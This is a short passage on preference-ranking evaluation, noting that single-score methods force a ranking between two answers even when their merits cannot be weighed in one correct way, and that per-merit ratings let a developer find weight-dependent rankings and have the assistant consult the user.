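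This test only works for pairs that annotators can rank. Every method here gives each answer a single number, so it will rank A and B even if, as Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, there is no single correct way to weigh their merits against each other. A developer with separate ratings for each merit can at least see which rankings depend on the exact weights, and have the assistant ask the user in those cases.
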